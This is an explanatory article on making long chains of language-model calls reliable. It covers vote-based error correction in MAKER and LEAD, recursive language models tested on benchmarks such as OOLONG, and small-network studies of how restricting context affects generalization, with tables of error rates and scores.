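To complete the puzzle, the system has to get 1,048,575 of these decisions right in a row, so its chance of success is this probability raised to the power of 1,048,575.

| Lead required (*k*) | Wrong decisions, *p* = 0.99 | Whole puzzle solved | Wrong decisions, *p* = 0.999 | Whole puzzle solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | about 0% | 1 in 1,000 | about 0% |
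| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | about 0% | 1 in 998,000 | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% | 1 in 997 million | 99.9% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 1 in 996 billion | over 99.9% |

At 99% accuracy, raising the required lead by one vote makes wrong decisions 99 times rarer, which is enough for a task about 99 times as long. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

Each call makes only one move because of the same arithmetic. If a call made 1,000 moves with 99% accuracy on each, only about one reply in 23,000 would be free of errors, and a vote needs several correct replies that match.

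### The model and the cost

Meyerson and colleagues first tested several models on a sample of moves. Among the proprietary ones, the reasoning model o3-mini made the fewest errors, but GPT-4.1 mini, which does not reason at length, cost much less for the same reliability. The open model gpt-oss-20B would have been cheaper still, but its hosting service was less dependable. The researchers chose GPT-4.1 mini with *k* = 3, which they estimated saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models.

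The run used at least three replies per move, or more than 3.1 million in total. One of the shortest replies was 256 tokens long, so the total output was probably over 800 million tokens. Meyerson and colleagues accept that a short program could do the same job, but they wanted to see how far a system of language models could go without an error. They report one full run, so the evidence that the system would usually succeed comes from the formula and the measured error rates.

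### Malformed replies as a warning sign

MAKER discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or breaks the required format, and asks again. Early tests used a program that repaired common formatting errors. But replies with formatting errors often contained reasoning errors too, and repairing them allowed wrong answers to be counted as votes. Long replies were also wrong more often, at about 10% for those over 700 tokens compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding a reply wastes little computation when it covers only one move.

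Discarding long replies and replies that needed repair helped most with errors that were not independent. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two of the million moves. The actual number was much higher when the program kept these replies, repairing them where needed, and discarding them reduced it.

Some shared errors remained. Move 10,241 took 18 votes, far more than any other. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but in the wrong replies the model mistook the first disk on one list, disk 14, for the top one and moved disk 13 onto that peg, although disk 2 was on top. The wrong replies also differed in where they placed disk 13 in the new list. Because each vote is for a move and a position together, this split the wrong votes between two candidates and made it easier for the right answer to win.

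### Steps that a model keeps getting wrong

Voting makes errors more likely if the model is wrong more than half the time. If the model picks the right answer with probability *p* = 0.4 and there is only one wrong answer, the right answer has a 23% chance of winning when a three-vote lead is required, and less than a 2% chance when a ten-vote lead is required.

Pushkin and Abbé found such steps in Checker Jumping, where models miscopied long rows of checkers. When every step runs in isolation, the next call receives the faulty board and has no earlier board to compare it with. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck. With isolated steps, o4-mini could not solve puzzles with more than 11 checkers per side.

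Their alternative, LEAD, gives the model more context when a step looks difficult:

1. The program asks for the next step several times, showing only the current board. If all the replies agree, it accepts the answer.
2. If they disagree, it asks for the next eight steps, starting once from the current board and once from the board before it.
3. It discards any reply that contradicts a step already taken, and asks again.
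4. Each remaining reply counts as a vote on the current step, and the program keeps asking until one answer leads by three.

Starting a reply earlier helps because a step can be hard at the beginning of a reply and easy in the middle. On one board with 15 checkers per side, GPT-5.2 got the hardest step right half the time when the reply started at that step, but every time when it started two steps earlier. Pushkin and Abbé find that a correct first step makes later steps more reliable, the opposite of self-conditioning, in which mistakes make later mistakes more likely.

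With LEAD, o4-mini solved 56% of puzzles with 12 checkers per side and 76% of those with 13. Without the votes from the earlier board, it solved none of the puzzles with 13. GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with 13 to 16 checkers per side and 80% of those with 17.

LEAD still depends on disagreement among votes to detect a hard step. On the puzzle with 17 checkers per side, GPT-5.2's votes agreed on wrong answers so often that Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of initial votes to 70 per step. A 323-move solution then took about 43.5 million tokens.

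A developer could avoid much of this expense by letting the model choose each move and using a few lines of code to update the board. Pushkin and Abbé banned tools to study the model's own abilities.

### Models that call themselves

In MAKER's puzzle run and in LEAD, people decided how to divide the task. Meyerson and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 mini split multiplication problems into smaller ones itself, with votes on both the splits and the answers. With enough votes, it solved all problems with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers.

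*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a method that gives the model much more freedom. The software stores the input as a variable in a Python environment and gives the model little more than its length. The model then writes code to inspect the input, split it and call a language model on the pieces. Only the start of anything the code prints is added to the model's context window, so neither the input nor the answer has to fit there.

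One of the tests, OOLONG, contains a long list of questions and asks, for instance, which type of question is most common. To count the questions about places, the model might write:

```
labels = [ask_model("Person, place, number or other? " + q)
          for q in questions]
print(labels.count("place"))
```

The sub-calls interpret each question, and Python does the counting. At a recursion depth of 1, each sub-call is an ordinary model call. At greater depths, a sub-call gets its own Python environment and can make further calls.

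The table gives results for GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5 mini answering the sub-calls. The last row shows F1 scores, and the other rows show percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Input in tokens | GPT-5 alone | Python, no sub-calls | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions about a body of code | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
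| Research questions over 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| OOLONG | 131,000 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| OOLONG, questions about pairs of entries | 32,000 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |

In the first two rows, most of the gain comes from keeping the input in Python, because many of these inputs are too long for GPT-5 to read at once. An ordinary coding agent that could open the documents as files scored 94.0% on the research questions. Sub-calls matter more in the last two rows, where the model has to judge nearly every entry or pair. The pairs test has only 20 questions, so its exact scores are uncertain. Its average cost per question rose from 16 cents for GPT-5 alone to 39 cents at depth 3.

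Finding a good way to divide a problem can be the hard part. On LongCoT-mini, a set of problems that need long chains of reasoning, the recursive design raised GPT-5.2's score from 38.7% to 50.6%. The gain came mostly from logic and chess, while the score in mathematics fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. When the prompt included hints on how to divide the problems, the overall score rose to 65.6%, and the recursive design did better than GPT-5.2 alone in every subject.

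### Does deeper recursion help?

Greater depth helped GPT-5 on the pairs test, but the open model Qwen3-Coder's score on OOLONG fell from 48.0% at depth 1 to 26.0% at depth 2. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to syntax errors in Qwen's code, which do more damage when the sub-calls also write code.

In a small reproduction from March 2026, Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, tested two other open models.

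| Model and test | Model alone | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3.2, finding a hidden item | 100% | 85% | 70% |
| Kimi K2, finding a hidden item | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, OOLONG | 0% | 42.1% | 33.7% |
| Kimi K2, OOLONG | 86.6% | 60.0% | 55.0% |

Each figure comes from a single run of 20 questions, so DeepSeek's drop from 85% to 70% amounts to three questions. DeepSeek's zero is also misleading, because the model found the answers but gave them in long explanations that the scorer rejected. More convincingly, recursion made Kimi worse on inputs it could read directly. These were at most 65,536 tokens long, half the length of those in the OOLONG test above.

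Recursion also took much longer. DeepSeek needed 3.6 seconds on average to find a hidden item without recursion, 89 seconds at depth 1 and 345 seconds at depth 2. In one of the deeper runs, it was supposed to find a "magic number" hidden in the text but answered with the magic numbers of nuclear physics, apparently from memory.

In theory, deep recursion is very powerful. Yang and colleagues, whose model can call itself on each part of a nested expression, studied what such a model can compute if it sees only a limited number of tokens, *S*, at once, including the input. When the model makes a call, the software sets the current text aside, starts a fresh one for the sub-problem and later passes back only the answer.

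| Recursion | What the model can solve |
| --- | --- |
| None | Problems that take at most roughly *S*² steps |
| Fixed depth | Any problem that needs memory proportional to *S* |
| Unlimited depth | Any problem that takes time exponential in *S* |

Recursion is more powerful than regularly summarizing the text and deleting the rest only when its depth is unlimited.

The proofs construct models that carry out every step correctly, and the number of tokens can grow exponentially. A real model may make a mistake in any call, and deeper recursion usually means more calls. So the theory is compatible with Wang's results, but a developer can't use it to choose a recursion depth.

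Yang and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model to search recursively for solutions to logic puzzles. It got 95% of medium puzzles right, but only 64% of puzzles harder than those it was trained on, where guessing would get 50%.

### Why hiding text can help

Recursion may also affect what a model learns. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (September 2026) trained small six-layer networks to evaluate expressions such as `add(square(double(2)), 1)`, keeping only the last digit of each result. One network saw all the working so far, while the other saw only the sub-problem it was solving, such as `square(4)`, and any answers returned to it.

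The network with the full view and the one with the restricted view were both nearly perfect on expressions whose working was no longer than in training. When the working was 25% to 50% longer, the full-view network got 24.5% right and the restricted-view network got 99.3%. When it was more than five times the training length, they got 9.7% and 76.4% right, respectively.

The full working can contain misleading clues. In one experiment, a value from deep inside the calculation always matched the final answer during training. When the researchers removed this pattern, the network with the full view still gave that value as its answer 92.7% of the time. The network without the full view, which could not see the pattern at the point where it would have been useful, answered 87.3% correctly.

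These are tiny networks trained on artificial problems, so the size of the effect may be very different in a large model. The results are also consistent with LEAD, where isolation did harm. The restricted network's accuracy dropped most when some sub-problems were longer than any it had seen in training, and o4-mini failed on isolated steps that involved copying long rows. Isolation removes irrelevant text, but it doesn't help if the model can't handle the individual piece.

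### What ordinary code still does

None of these systems uses a formal solver, but all of them rely on conventional code.

| System | Work of the language model | Work of ordinary code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MAKER | Chooses each move and writes the new position | Passes on the position, discards suspect replies, counts votes |
| LEAD | Chooses each move and writes the new board | Counts votes, detects disagreement, compares replies with earlier steps |
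| Recursive language models | Writes code and answers the sub-calls | Stores the input, runs the code, makes the sub-calls |
| Recursive model of Yang and colleagues | Solves sub-problems and decides when to make a call | Keeps the stack, passes on questions and answers |

MAKER is a borderline hybrid. Its code never computes a move, but it rejects any position that doesn't contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. A position with a disk missing, the same kind of error as the lost checkers in Checker Jumping, therefore can't win a vote. For everything else, the system relies on what *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) calls stochastic redundancy, as opposed to deterministic checking. Redundancy makes an error unlikely as long as the model doesn't keep repeating it, but a check catches the error even if the model does. On move 10,241, a simple test for legal moves would have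 rejected both wrong candidates.

Recursive language models are more clearly hybrids, because Python can do exact work such as counting. But the model writes the program, and nothing guarantees that it divides the task sensibly or that the sub-calls return correct answers. Recursive language models closely resemble the models that decide when to run code.

Ordinary code handles every part of the Tower of Hanoi better than a language model does. Splitting a task among model calls makes more sense when the steps require understanding language, as in sorting thousands of questions by topic, because no simple program can do or check those steps. But voting is also harder for such tasks, because MAKER counts two answers as the same only if they match exactly, and free-text answers rarely do. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing,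 but that judgment could be wrong.
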